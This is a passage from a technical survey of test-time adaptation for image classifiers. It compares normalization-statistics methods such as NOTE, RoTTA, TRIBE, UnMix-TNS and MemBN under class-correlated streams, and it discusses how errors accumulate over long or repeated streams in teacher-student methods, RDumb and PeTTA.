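Instance-aware batch norm, the normalization layer in NOTE, starts from the stored statistics and corrects them separately for each image. Let $\bar\mu_c$ and $\bar\sigma_c$ be the stored mean and standard deviation of channel $c$, and let $\tilde\mu_{b,c}$ be the channel's mean over the $L$ positions of image $b$. The layer uses

$$\mu_{b,c}=\bar\mu_c+\psi\!\left(\tilde\mu_{b,c}-\bar\mu_c;\;\frac{4\,\bar\sigma_c}{\sqrt{L}}\right),\qquad \psi(x;\lambda)=\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max(|x|-\lambda,\,0).$$

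The function $\psi$ is a soft threshold that sets deviations smaller than $\lambda$ to zero and shrinks larger ones by $\lambda$. If the positions were independent draws from the stored distribution, the image mean would have a standard deviation of $\bar\sigma_c/\sqrt L$, so the layer responds only to deviations of more than four such standard deviations. The threshold for the variance is $4\bar\sigma_c^2\sqrt{2/(L-1)}$. Gong and colleagues use the factor 4 in all their experiments.

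| Size of the feature map | Threshold for the mean, in $\bar\sigma_c$ | Threshold for the variance, in $\bar\sigma_c^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 4 | 1.00 | 1.46 |

After the layer subtracts the corrected mean, the image's remaining deviation is at most the threshold. In an early layer with large feature maps, a foggy image whose mean is off by 0.5 standard deviations is left with a deviation of only 0.13 standard deviations. In a late layer with 4 × 4 maps, the full 0.5 remains, which is desirable if the deviation is evidence of the class.

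The layer preserves strong evidence less well. If a bicycle raises a bicycle detector's mean to seven standard deviations above normal, only one of the seven would remain after the correction. A variance cannot fall by more than its whole value, so the variance threshold prevents the layer from ever correcting a loss of contrast in maps with 33 positions or fewer.

The thresholds also assume that positions in an image are independent, which is unrealistic because neighbouring positions look alike. The means of clean images must therefore vary much more than $\bar\sigma_c/\sqrt L$, so the layer will often alter them, especially where $L$ is large. This is presumably why the layer has to be present in training. Gong and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks with it from the start. For ImageNet, they added it to a trained ResNet-18 and continued training for 30 epochs on clean images.

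With no other adaptation, these networks had an error of 24.6% on CIFAR10-C and 54.5% on CIFAR100-C, regardless of image order. Ordinary networks had errors of 42.3% and 66.6% with source statistics, and 21.6% and 46.6% with BN adapt on shuffled streams. Instance-aware batch norm thus achieves 86% of BN adapt's error reduction on CIFAR10-C and 61% on CIFAR100-C, without depending on the batch. Some of its improvement may come from the changed training, because the unadapted comparison networks used ordinary batch normalization.

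The soft threshold in NOTE's normalization layer reduces error. On correlated CIFAR100-C, Gong and colleagues replaced the layer with instance normalization, which removes each image's channel means completely, and kept the rest of NOTE. The error rose from 47.0% to 52.5%, probably because complete correction removes class evidence along with the corruption.

### Selecting channels and matching quantiles

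Channel-selective normalization keeps the source statistics in channels that respond strongly to class and uses test statistics only in the others. It leaves the network's weights unchanged, but finding the class-sensitive channels requires labelled data, normally from the source domain.

Re-estimating the statistics from a test batch should help when the batch mean is closer than the source mean to the reference mean. The source mean is off by the size of the domain shift, say half a standard deviation in fog. As calculated earlier, the mean of a single-class batch is off by 0.22 standard deviations in the brightness channel and by 0.71 in a channel where class explains half the variance. Re-estimation therefore helps the first channel and harms the second.

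In a balanced batch of 64, the class error falls to about $0.13\,\eta$, and both channels should use test statistics. A selection that protects the network on a skewed stream therefore corrects less than it could on a shuffled one. Choosing again for each batch would avoid this loss, but an unlabelled batch gives only the sum of the fog and class effects.

Adaptive quantile recalibration (2025) corrects more than the mean and variance. For each channel, it maps the quantiles of the test features onto those of the source features, so the test median, for example, maps to the source median. This can repair a change in the shape of the distribution, such as a long tail caused by noise, which shifting and rescaling cannot remove. The source quantiles have to be computed from training features, because an ordinary batch-norm network stores only means and variances. The network does not need to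 be retrained.

Matching the source distribution more closely does not protect against class skew. In the two-class channel, the source features have a median of 0, halfway between A and B. When a batch contains only A, quantile matching moves the median A image to 0 and half of the A images to B's side, as BN adapt does. Because it matches the whole distribution, it also gives some A images the low values that B images had in training. The method therefore needs a batch, or a longer record of the stream, in which the classes are reasonably balanced.

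## Balancing the samples behind the statistics

When a stream shows only cars, a method can still estimate balanced statistics if it has kept information about the pedestrians and bicycles it saw earlier. NOTE and RoTTA keep images, TRIBE and UnMix-TNS keep several sets of statistics, and MemBN keeps the statistics of past batches. All five, published between 2022 and 2024, have much lower errors than BN adapt on correlated streams. But NOTE, RoTTA and TRIBE sort images by predicted class, so they depend on predictions that drift may already have made inaccurate.

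### NOTE's memory during a run of cars

NOTE, the method of Gong and colleagues, stores 64 test images with their predicted classes. It also counts how often the network has predicted each class since the stream began. Once the memory is full, prediction-balanced reservoir sampling decides what happens to each new image:

1. Find the class or classes with the most images in memory.
2. If the new image's predicted class is not among them, put the image in the place of a random one from those classes.
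3. Otherwise, let it replace a random stored image of its own predicted class $k$ with probability $s_k/n_k$, where $s_k$ is the number of stored images of that class and $n_k$ the number of times the network has predicted it.

Suppose a memory with room for six images holds two cars, two pedestrians and two bicycles, and the network has predicted each class 20 times. Then 100 cars arrive in a row. All three classes are tied for the most images, so step 3 applies and a new car can only replace a stored car. The first new car has a 2/21 chance of entering, about 10%, and the last has less than 2%. The memory still holds two pedestrians and two bicycles at the end of the run.

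If the memory starts empty, it fills with six cars. Each of the first three pedestrians is then certain to replace a car, which leaves three of each, and the first bicycle replaces a random car or pedestrian.

Mislabeled samples enter the memory more easily than correctly labeled ones. If the network labels ten of the 100 cars as bicycles, the last of these still has a 2/30 chance of replacing a stored bicycle, because the count for bicycles has grown so little. Each real bicycle stays in memory through all ten with probability 20/30. If the network had predicted only two bicycles before the run, the probability of staying would be 2/12, so a long balanced history helps keep real bicycles in memory.

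After every 64 test images, NOTE passes the stored images through the network, moves the running statistics toward theirs with $m=0.01$, and takes one entropy-lowering gradient step on the affine parameters. (The published formula multiplies both the mean and the variance by 64/63, a correction that makes sense only for the variance.)

### What the balancing adds in NOTE

Gong and colleagues tested the memory with and without instance-aware batch norm, the layer that corrects each image separately. These are classification errors, averaged over three runs:

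| Method | CIFAR10-C, correlated (%) | Shuffled (%) | CIFAR100-C, correlated (%) | Shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Instance-aware norm alone | 24.6 | 24.6 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| Balanced memory alone | 27.5 | 25.8 | 51.7 | 51.3 |
| Instance-aware norm and plain memory | 20.5 | 20.7 | 48.2 | 48.3 |
| Instance-aware norm and balanced memory | 21.1 | 20.1 | 47.0 | 46.4 |

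The "plain memory" uses reservoir sampling, which gives every image seen so far the same chance of being in memory, without using predictions. On correlated CIFAR10-C, it does as well as the balanced memory. Balancing gains only 0.3 points on average over the two correlated streams, though Gong and colleagues conclude that it helps. The classes in these streams balance out over time, so a random sample of past images is already roughly balanced. Balancing helps a little more on CIFAR100-C, where 64 random images cover only about 47 of the 100 classes and a balanced memory can cover 64.

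The rows with a memory presumably include the gradient steps, so the improvement does not come from the statistics alone. For streams known to be shuffled, Gong and colleagues also tried using the test batches directly, with a learning rate ten times as high. This lowered the error from 20.1% to 17.6% on CIFAR10-C and from 46.4% to 41.0% on CIFAR100-C, but raised it from 70.3% to 71.7% on ImageNet-C.

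On recordings in their natural order, NOTE was the only method compared that had a lower error than the unadapted network on all three datasets. It reduced the error from 12.3% to 10.9% on KITTI, from 62.6% to 51.0% on HARTH, and from 50.2% to 45.4% on ExtraSensory.

### RoTTA's preference for recent, confident images

NOTE never forgets its counts, so after 1,000 foggy images of a class and then 1,000 grainy ones, about half of that class's places still hold foggy images. RoTTA, by Yuan and colleagues, favors newer images. Its memory also holds $N=64$ images and divides the space equally among the $C$ classes. Each image has a score that rises with its age $A$, counted in later arrivals, and with the entropy $U$ of its prediction:

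$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}}+\frac{U}{\ln C}.$$

If the predicted class has less than its share of the memory and there is free space, the method adds the new image. If the class is below its share but the memory is full, the method compares the new image with the highest-scoring stored image from the largest class or classes. If the class already has its share, the method compares the new image with the highest-scoring stored image of that class. In both comparisons, it keeps the image with the lower score.

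A new image starts with a score of 0.5 plus its scaled entropy $U/\ln C$. A stored image with a scaled entropy of 0.1 scores 0.83 after 64 arrivals, so a new image can replace it only if the new image's scaled entropy is below 0.33. The age term never exceeds 1, so a very uncertain new image cannot replace a confident stored one, no matter how old the stored one is.

During a long run of cars, the stored bicycle images get older because only images with the same predicted class can replace them. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that old and unreliable images can stay in memory because class balance has priority. They give such images less weight in the training loss, but the normalization statistics count all stored images equally. If fog sets in during the run, the stored bicycle images still contribute clear-weather features to the statistics.

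On correlated streams whose corruptions change over time, removing RoTTA's memory of stored images raised its error from 25.2% to 47.1% on CIFAR10-C and from 35.0% to 46.3% on CIFAR100-C. These increases include effects on both the statistics and the gradient steps, since both use the stored images.

### TRIBE: separate statistics for each predicted class

Su and colleagues, in *Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation*, replace stored images with stored statistics. Their method, TRIBE, uses a balanced batch-norm layer that keeps a mean $\mu_k$ and a variance $\sigma_k^2$ for every class $k$ in every channel. With $\tilde\mu_b$ for the channel's mean over the positions of image $b$ and $\hat y_b$ for its predicted class, the update of the mean is

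$$\mu_k\leftarrow\mu_k+\eta\sum_{b:\,\hat y_b=k}\left(\tilde\mu_b-\mu_k\right),$$

and the variance has a similar rule. The rate $\eta$ is 0.0005 times the number of classes $K$. The layer then normalizes every image with

$$\mu=\frac1K\sum_k\mu_k,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1K\sum_k\left[\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2\right].$$

With ten classes and correct predictions, a run of cars changes only the cars' statistics, so the combined mean moves at most a tenth of the way toward the cars' mean. If fog begins during the run, the same limit applies, and the combined mean covers only a tenth of the shift until other classes arrive.

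Su and colleagues tested the layer without gradient steps on streams that were correlated and also imbalanced overall. The table gives errors over all images on CIFAR10-C, with the corruptions in sequence. The ratios are between the most common class and the rarest.

| Statistics | Balanced (%) | 10 to 1 (%) | 100 to 1 (%) | 200 to 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 43.5 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 41.7 |
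| Running, $m=0.05$ | 46.3 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 45.4 |
| Running, $m=0.005$ | 29.5 | 36.4 | 44.4 | 46.7 |
| Instance-aware | 27.3 | 31.7 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| Balanced batch norm | 24.7 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

On the balanced stream, a running average with a longer memory removes most of the damage without sorting the samples. It doesn't help when the imbalance is 100 to 1 or more, as expected from the update rule for a lasting imbalance. Balanced batch norm keeps most of its advantage at these ratios. On CIFAR100-C, where imbalance matters less because there are many classes, its advantage at 100 to 1 was only 0.9 points, with an error of 39.6% compared with 40.5% for running statistics with $m=0.05$.

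TRIBE adds self-training, in which the network learns from its own confident predictions on altered copies of the images. An anchor loss limits how far the network moves by penalizing differences between its predictions and those of a copy whose weights are frozen but whose normalization statistics still adapt. On CIFAR10-C, TRIBE's error rose from 16.1% on the balanced stream to 19.2% on the 200-to-1 stream, while RoTTA's rose from 25.2% to 32.5% and NOTE's from 31.1% to 45.5%. On correlated ImageNet-C, TRIBE's error was 62.3% and RoTTA's 66.9%.

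### Common, rare and absent classes

As mentioned earlier, Su and colleagues expect biased statistics to hurt the rare classes, but their results with normalization alone point the other way. If the error over all images is higher than the average of the classes' separate errors, the common classes do worse than the rare ones. These are errors on CIFAR10-C at 100 to 1:

| Method | Over all images (%) | Average over classes (%) |
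|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 41.7 | 43.6 |
| BN adapt | 70.0 | 50.7 |
| Running statistics, $m=0.05$ | 43.5 | 32.3 |
| NOTE | 42.6 | 30.8 |
| Balanced batch norm | 29.0 | 26.4 |
| Balanced batch norm and self-training | 36.6 | 65.9 |
| TRIBE | 19.5 | 24.7 |

With BN adapt and running statistics, the common classes do much worse, as in the earlier two-class example. Common classes also form the longest runs, so their images more often share a batch with others of the same class.

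Self-training reverses the pattern. Adding it to balanced batch norm without the anchor raised the average error over classes from 26.4% to 65.9%, so the network must have nearly stopped recognizing some of the rare classes. The anchor prevents most of this increase in error, though rare classes still do worse than common ones under TRIBE.

Mislabelled images may explain why NOTE's error over all images is high even though its memory is balanced. If one class is 200 times as common as another and the network mistakes 2% of the common class's images for the rare class, these mistakes outnumber the rare class's real images by four to one. The memory is then balanced by predicted class but not by true class. Results on a second kind of stream fit this explanation. When the roles of common and rare classes changed with each corruption, NOTE's error at 200 to 1 was 29.7%, compared with 45.5% when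 they stayed fixed.

A memory cannot hold images of a class that has not appeared yet. If a ten-class stream starts with a run of cars, NOTE's memory fills with 64 cars, while RoTTA's stops at seven because the other places are reserved for other classes. In both cases, the statistics describe only cars. In balanced batch norm, the absent classes keep their initial values, which are presumably the source statistics, since an ordinary network does not store statistics for each class. These values keep the combined estimate close to the source but leave most of the corruption uncorrected.

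### When the predicted labels are wrong

During a long run of images from one class, mislabelled images distort the statistics of balanced batch norm just as they distorted the balanced memory in the earlier two-class calculation.

Su and colleagues report a set of ablations that show how much depends on the predictions. They combined self-training with different ways of computing the statistics and of keeping the predictions stable. The averaged teacher is a slowly updated copy that supplies the pseudo-labels, as in RoTTA. These are errors on correlated CIFAR10-C with balanced classes and changing corruptions:

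| Training | Running statistics from the stream (%) | Running statistics from RoTTA's memory (%) | Balanced batch norm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | – | 24.7 |
| Self-training alone | 46.0 | 58.5 | 88.4 |
| With an averaged teacher | 44.1 | 25.2 | 21.6 |
| With an anchor | 40.3 | 25.5 | 16.1 |

Unregulated self-training hardly affects the error with running statistics from the stream, which ignore the labels. With balanced batch norm, it raises the error from 24.7% to 88.4%, almost the 90% of random guessing. RoTTA's memory also makes the result worse in that row, but lowers the error by 15 to 19 points once a teacher or an anchor steadies the predictions. Sorting by predicted class can therefore be either the best option or the worst, depending on the quality of the predictions. (The rows may not use exactly the same training loss, because the comparison groups RoTTA's with TRIBE's.)

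Su and colleagues suggest that errors from self-training accumulate and distort the balanced statistics. Yuan and colleagues similarly warn that overly aggressive updates make their memory's class balance unreliable. Neither experiment separates the effect of bad labels on the statistics from their effect on the gradient steps. A direct test would sort images by their true classes while leaving the training labels unchanged, then repeat the run with a known share of the true classes replaced by wrong ones.

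TRIBE also has a setting $\gamma$ that makes the statistics depend less on the pseudo-labels by applying part of each class's update to all the other classes. At $\gamma=1$ the classes no longer have separate updates. Su and colleagues use $\gamma=0$ on CIFAR10-C, 0.1 on CIFAR100-C and 0.5 on ImageNet-C, where they consider the pseudo-labels highly untrustworthy. On CIFAR10-C at 100 to 1, TRIBE's error rose from 19.5% at $\gamma=0$ to 29.0% at 0.9 and 43.3% at 1. Even the small separation between classes that remains at 0.9 helped a great deal, at least on this dataset, where most predictions are right.

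### UnMix-TNS: groups without predicted classes

Tomar, Vray and colleagues (2024), in *Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics*, group images by their features instead. In each layer, UnMix-TNS keeps $K$ components, each with its own means and variances. They start from the source statistics plus random offsets. For image $b$, the layer computes the cosine similarity $s_{b,k}$ between the image's channel means and those of component $k$, and turns the similarities into shares:

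$$p_{b,k}=\frac{\exp(s_{b,k}/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(s_{b,j}/\tau)}.$$

A small temperature $\tau$ gives nearly the whole image to the closest component. In each channel, the layer then normalizes the image with the mean

$$\bar\mu_b=\frac1K\sum_k\left[(1-p_{b,k})\,\mu_k+p_{b,k}\,\tilde\mu_b\right]$$

and moves each component toward the images assigned to it:

$$\mu_k\leftarrow\mu_k+\frac{\lambda}{B}\sum_b p_{b,k}\left(\tilde\mu_b-\mu_k\right).$$

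The combined variance includes the spread between components. Since an image's shares add up to 1, its mean always has a weight of $1/K$ in $\bar\mu_b$. If all cars match one component, a run of cars leaves the other components unchanged. Balanced batch norm has much the same effect, but it relies on a classifier to identify the cars.

The table gives errors on correlated streams, with one corruption at a time or with all 15 mixed:

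| Statistics | CIFAR10-C (%) | CIFAR100-C (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | CIFAR10-C, mixed (%) | CIFAR100-C, mixed (%) | ImageNet-C, mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 82.0 |
| BN adapt | 76.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 | 79.2 | 94.3 | 96.6 |
| RoTTA's layer, no memory | 54.3 | 44.6 | 71.3 | 77.3 | 82.4 | 91.1 |
| UnMix-TNS | 27.0 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 41.9 | 50.1 | 84.3 |

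With one corruption at a time, UnMix-TNS does about as well as the full RoTTA method, which had errors of 27.7%, 43.5% and 70.2% on the same streams. It does so without stored images, pseudo-labels or gradient steps, so a balanced estimate evidently does not require predicted classes. On mixed corruptions, UnMix-TNS is worse than no adaptation on two of the three datasets. Feature similarity can reflect the corruption as well as the class, and UnMix-TNS averages its components equally in either case.

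UnMix-TNS also complements LAME, which does not correct for the corruption. With one corruption at a time, adding UnMix-TNS lowered LAME's error from 30.6% to 5.4% on CIFAR10-C and from 79.3% to 64.1% on ImageNet-C.

### MemBN: a queue of past batches

Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *MemBN* (2024), do not group images at all. Each layer keeps the means and variances of the last 128 test batches and averages them with equal weight. The variance includes the spread between batch means. The layer then gives the source statistics a weight of

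$$\alpha=\left(\frac{d_{\text{mem}}}{d_{\text{mem}}+d_{\text{src}}}\right)^{0.3},$$

where $d_{\text{mem}}$ and $d_{\text{src}}$ are the distances of the current batch's statistics from the queue's average and from the source statistics. The exponent strongly favors the source, which receives 81% of the weight when the distances are equal and still 49% when it is ten times as far away as the queue's average.

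To track domain changes, MemBN empties every queue when a new batch is unusually far from a layer's average. On a CIFAR10-C stream with changing corruptions and batches of 200, a queue without this reset had an error of 21.1%, worse than BN adapt's 14.5%. The reset lowered the error to 14.4%, and blending with the source statistics lowered it to 12.3%. But the reset rule doesn't use labels, so the first pedestrians after a very long run of cars could look like a new domain and trigger a reset.

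On ImageNet-C in correlated order, these were the errors without gradient steps for different batch sizes:

| Method | 64 (%) | 16 (%) | 4 (%) | 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source statistics | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| BN adapt | 96.5 | 98.4 | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| NOTE | 79.8 | 81.7 | 85.4 | 83.4 |
| MemBN | 74.5 | 76.5 | 78.6 | 83.2 |

Kang and colleagues set NOTE's memory to the batch size, so with batches of four it held only four images, while MemBN kept statistics from 512. The comparison is fairest at a batch size of 64, where MemBN's error was 5.3 points lower. It is unclear how much of MemBN's improvement comes from the queue, because the separate tests of the queue, the reset and the blend did not use a correlated stream.

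### Memory and delay on a device

Gong and colleagues say NOTE needs negligible extra memory because it stores only predicted labels, but their algorithm also stores the images. Sixty-four color images of 224 × 224 pixels take 9.6 MB at one byte per value. Tomar and colleagues object that privacy rules may forbid storing the images.

Statistics can take up more memory than images. A ResNet-50 has 26,560 batch-norm channels, and its weights occupy about 102 MB. At four bytes per number, sixteen UnMix-TNS components would need 3.4 MB and MemBN's queues 27 MB. Balanced batch norm needs 212 MB for 1,000 classes, about twice as much as the weights. TRIBE has separate normalization layers in its teacher, student and anchor. With ten classes, one set of these statistics takes 2.1 MB.

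Su and colleagues measured the time per CIFAR10-C image on a desktop graphics card as 0.5 milliseconds for BN adapt, 0.9 for Tent, 2.0 for NOTE, 3.3 for RoTTA and 4.3 for TRIBE. NOTE can classify each image as it arrives because it normalizes with stored statistics and the image's own. However, it also runs a forward and a backward pass over 64 stored images after every 64 arrivals, and a slow device has to fit these in between predictions.

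MemBN can also process one image at a time, which avoids waiting for a full batch, but its queue then covers 128 images instead of the 8,192 covered with batches of 64. On the correlated ImageNet-C stream, processing single images raised its error by 8.7 points. A longer queue might recover some of that loss but would use more memory.

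## What accumulates over long and recurring streams

Drift in the normalization statistics depends on recent data and does not grow with the length of the stream as long as the weights stay fixed. Changes to the affine parameters can keep accumulating, because each gradient step starts where the previous one ended. Over millions of images, gradient steps reduced the accuracy of several methods to far below that of the unadapted network, while BN adapt, which takes no gradient steps, kept its initial accuracy.

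### How errors add up

The running mean is a weighted average of the starting value and the batch means, so it can't be further from the reference than the furthest of these values. The weight of each batch shrinks as new ones arrive, so when a stream repeats the same images in the same order, the running mean goes through practically the same values on each pass, and later passes do no more harm than the second.

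*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* splits each change in the weights $\theta$ into the step $d_n$ that the true labels would have given and an error $\epsilon_n$ from wrong pseudo-labels:

$$\theta_n=\theta_{n-1}+d_n+\epsilon_n .$$

If the errors point in random directions, their sum typically grows as $\sqrt n$ over $n$ passes, so it is about 4.5 times as large after twenty passes as after one. If they share a direction, such as toward a class that the network over-predicts, the sum is twenty times as large. Later steps can undo part of this error, but only while most pseudo-labels are right. Maharana and colleagues call the process error accumulation and distinguish it from catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses what it learned in training.

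### Twenty passes over the same images

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* (September 2026) has the most extensive measurements. The researchers repeated the standard sequences of CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C twenty times without resetting the networks between passes. They did the same with ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, where a network trained on photographs has to classify other kinds of pictures. A fifth stream, CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions), has 7.5 million images and no repetition. Most methods kept the settings their inventors had chosen for a single pass.

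These are average accuracies on ImageNet-C for a batch-norm ResNet-50. CoTTA, its variant PETAL, AdaContrast and RoTTA each train one copy of the network (the student) with the help of a slowly updated copy (the teacher).

| Method | 1 pass, batches of 64 (%) | 20 passes, 64 (%) | 1 pass, batches of 10 (%) | 20 passes, 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| BN adapt | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.0 | 26.9 |
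| Tent | 37.3 | 11.1 | 31.2 | 4.7 |
| EATA | 42.0 | 43.3 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| CoTTA | 36.8 | 52.8 | 26.4 | 3.8 |
| AdaContrast | 34.8 | 18.8 | 33.3 | 2.3 |
| RoTTA | 32.4 | 13.2 | 29.2 | 24.4 |
| PETAL | 32.9 | 36.8 | 20.6 | 3.9 |

BN adapt's accuracy is almost the same over one pass and over twenty. With batches of 64, Tent's gradient steps raise accuracy 5.9 points above BN adapt's over one pass, but lower it 20.3 points below over twenty. The twenty-pass average includes the good first pass, so Tent's accuracy over the other nineteen must have been about 9.7%. Accumulation can also help. At the same batch size, CoTTA gained 16 points from the longer stream, more than any other method in the table.

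The four teacher-student methods ended at least one point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 cases across the five long streams and both batch sizes. Tent did so in nine of its ten cases. On CCC with batches of 64, the four teacher-student methods scored between 1.1% and 13.1%, compared with 16.8% for the unadapted network and 27.3% for BN adapt.

Short tests can miss this collapse. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw none when they ran Tent on CIFAR10-C for 256 batches. Their network, optimizer and learning rate were apparently the same as in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework*, where one pass takes about 2,350 batches of 64. In that paper, Tent's accuracy over one pass was 77.8%, already slightly below BN adapt's 79.2%, and over twenty passes it averaged 20.1%.

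Each method's normalization was also run without gradient steps to isolate the effect of the statistics. Over the four repeated datasets with batches of 64, average accuracy was 51.1% with batch statistics, 50.7% with AdaContrast's running statistics and 46.3% with RoTTA's, compared with 41.4% for the unadapted network. There are no single-pass results for the two running averages, but the update rule implies that later passes should barely differ from the first. These results show that stream length alone does not ruin the statistics, but none of the main streams had a deliberate class skew, so the statistics could still fail on a skewed stream.

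### Batches of ten

Smaller batches made most of the long-run declines worse. Averaged over all five streams, CoTTA's accuracy fell from 42.7% with batches of 64 to 16.9% with batches of 10, PETAL's from 41.1% to 31.5%, and AdaContrast's from 38.2% to 26.0%. The researchers suggest poorer batch statistics and the larger number of steps as possible causes.

The larger number of steps is not a sufficient explanation by itself, because the researchers also lowered the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Reducing the batch size from 64 to 10 multiplies the number of steps by 6.4, divides the learning rate by 6.4 and, if the errors of single images are independent, makes each gradient $\sqrt{6.4}$ times as noisy. With plain gradient descent, these factors would cancel, and the random error accumulated over the same images would be unchanged.

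RoTTA's results support the idea that normalization statistics contribute to the accuracy lost with smaller batches. It normalizes with running statistics from its memory, which batch size hardly affects, and its average accuracy was 38.1% with batches of 64 and 39.3% with batches of ten. AdaContrast is a counterexample, because the full method lost twelve points with the smaller batches while its running statistics alone lost only half a point.

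The teacher may account for some of the difference. Its weights are a moving average of the student's, usually with a weight of 0.999 on the old value, so the average spans roughly 1,000 steps. Those steps cover 64,000 images with batches of 64 but 10,000 with batches of ten. If the 0.999 weight isn't changed, smaller batches let the student's mistakes reach the teacher after fewer images.

### A teacher with fixed weights

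A moving average of weights delays the decline but does not prevent it. After $n$ steps, the original weights make up $0.999^n$ of the teacher, and the weights of past students make up the rest. With 5,000 images per corruption and batches of 64, one pass over ImageNet-C takes about 1,200 steps, which leaves the original weights with a 30% share. After three passes, their share is below 3%.

The researchers tested this with one training loss from CoTTA and one from AdaContrast, without the rest of either method. Accuracy started to fall after the second or third pass over ImageNet-C. Over twenty passes, the CoTTA loss gave an average accuracy of 7.9% with the usual teacher and 31.3% with a teacher whose weights never changed. For the AdaContrast loss, the figures were 22.1% and 36.9%. Both networks computed fresh statistics for every batch, so the decline must have come from changes that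 accumulated in the weights.

Fixing the teacher's weights in the complete methods raised average accuracy over the five streams by 2.4 to 12.2 points with batches of 64. But a fixed teacher also limits how much the student can learn, and on the long ImageNet-C stream CoTTA's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 35.4%. A teacher updated ten times more slowly than usual did better than a fixed one over 20 passes, but worse by the end of 100.

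Even a teacher with fixed weights needs suitable statistics. Fixing the teacher's statistics at their source values as well lowered average accuracy on the four repeated datasets from 57.1% to 51.7% for AdaContrast, from 49.8% to 38.7% for CoTTA and from 52.2% to 41.6% for RoTTA. CoTTA's accuracy fell because its teacher became less accurate. With fixed weights and batch statistics, the teacher is BN adapt, which is 31.4% accurate on ImageNet-C. With source statistics, it is the unadapted network, which is 18.0% accurate, and the student it trained reached 17.6%.

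Keeping the teacher fixed stops errors from accumulating in its weights but leaves it exposed to class skew. On a long CIFAR10-C stream with correlated classes, methods with fixed teachers did better than their original versions, but their accuracy still fell as the correlation increased.

### Long-run decline without batch statistics

Niu and colleagues ran a test in which statistics cannot be the cause. They presented ImageNet-C in class order, one corruption after another, to their group-norm ResNet-50 and layer-norm transformer and never reset the networks between corruptions. These are accuracies at the highest severity, first with a fresh start for each corruption and then with continuous adaptation:

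| Method | Group norm, fresh start (%) | Group norm, continuous (%) | Layer norm, fresh start (%) | Layer norm, continuous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 22.0 | 0.4 | 47.3 | 2.3 |
| DeYO | 43.9 | 9.7 | 62.3 | 43.2 |
| ROID | 39.5 | 39.6 | 54.8 | 56.8 |
| SAR | 37.2 | 27.4 | 58.0 | 60.9 |
| SAR² | 51.7 | 49.3 | 64.6 | 63.4 |

DeYO, which uses shape information to choose the images it learns from, is among the better methods when it starts fresh. In the continuous test on the group-norm network, it did well on the three noise corruptions, but its accuracy dropped to 7.4% on defocus blur and never recovered.

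SAR's accuracy rose and fell over the stream. Prior adaptation to Gaussian noise raised its accuracy on shot noise from 36.5% to 46.1%, but the same history later hurt its accuracy on blur, which fell to 3.0% by zoom blur. Accuracy recovered to 70.6% on brightness, then fell to 0.9% on pixelation. Earlier adaptation can therefore help a network on a similar corruption and harm it on a different one, so the order of domains matters as well as the length of the stream.

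ROID loses nothing in the continuous test. It keeps mixing the source weights back into the adapted ones, so old errors fade from the weights much as old batches fade from a running mean. (It also corrects its predictions for class imbalance, which may account for part of its stability.)

SAR² adds two penalties to SAR. It stores an average feature vector, or centroid, for each predicted class and updates it when images of that class arrive. Let $c_{ij}$ be the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ across the centroids, $D$ the number of features, and $p'$ the network's prediction for the average of all the centroids. The penalties, which the authors call redundancy and inequity, are

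$$R=\frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}^2,\qquad I=\ln K+\sum_{k=1}^{K}p'_k\ln p'_k$$

for $K$ classes. $R$ is large when many features vary together. $I$ is zero when the average centroid gives no class an advantage, and it reaches $\ln K$ when the network is certain about one class. During a run of cars, only the car centroid changes, so the average still represents the other classes. This is the same idea as TRIBE's separate statistics for each class, and it likewise depends on pseudo-labels. SAR² took 226 seconds for 50,000 images, about twice as long as SAR.

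### RDumb and PeTTA

Periodic resets are an older and simpler solution. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced the CCC benchmark in *RDumb* and found that most methods of the time collapsed on it. Their method, also called RDumb, returns the model to its initial state every 1,000 steps. In 2024, Hoang, Vo and Do introduced PeTTA in *Persistent Test-Time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. PeTTA combines a class-balanced memory and RoTTA-style normalization with penalties for moving away from the source model, and it adjusts how fast its teacher updates during adaptation.

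*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* includes later tests of both methods. The table gives accuracies. Every stream except CCC is twenty passes long.

| Stream | No adaptation (%) | RDumb, 64 (%) | PeTTA, 64 (%) | RDumb, 10 (%) | PeTTA, 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 56.5 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 76.8 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 41.7 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 37.8 |
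| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 47.5 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 40.5 |
| DomainNet-126 | 54.7 | 59.0 | 57.2 | 51.5 | 55.8 |
| CCC | 16.8 | 37.0 | 13.4 | 28.1 | 13.7 |

With batches of 64, RDumb's average of 53.3% was the highest in the comparison, ahead of the methods with fixed teachers. The researchers object that its accuracy drops sharply after every reset and that no single reset interval will suit every stream. Both objections are fair, but the averages already include the drops. With batches of ten, PeTTA did better than RDumb on all four repeated streams, perhaps because its statistics do not come from single batches. On CCC, where domains do not simply repeat, PeTTA did worse than the unadapted network.

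### What a reset restores

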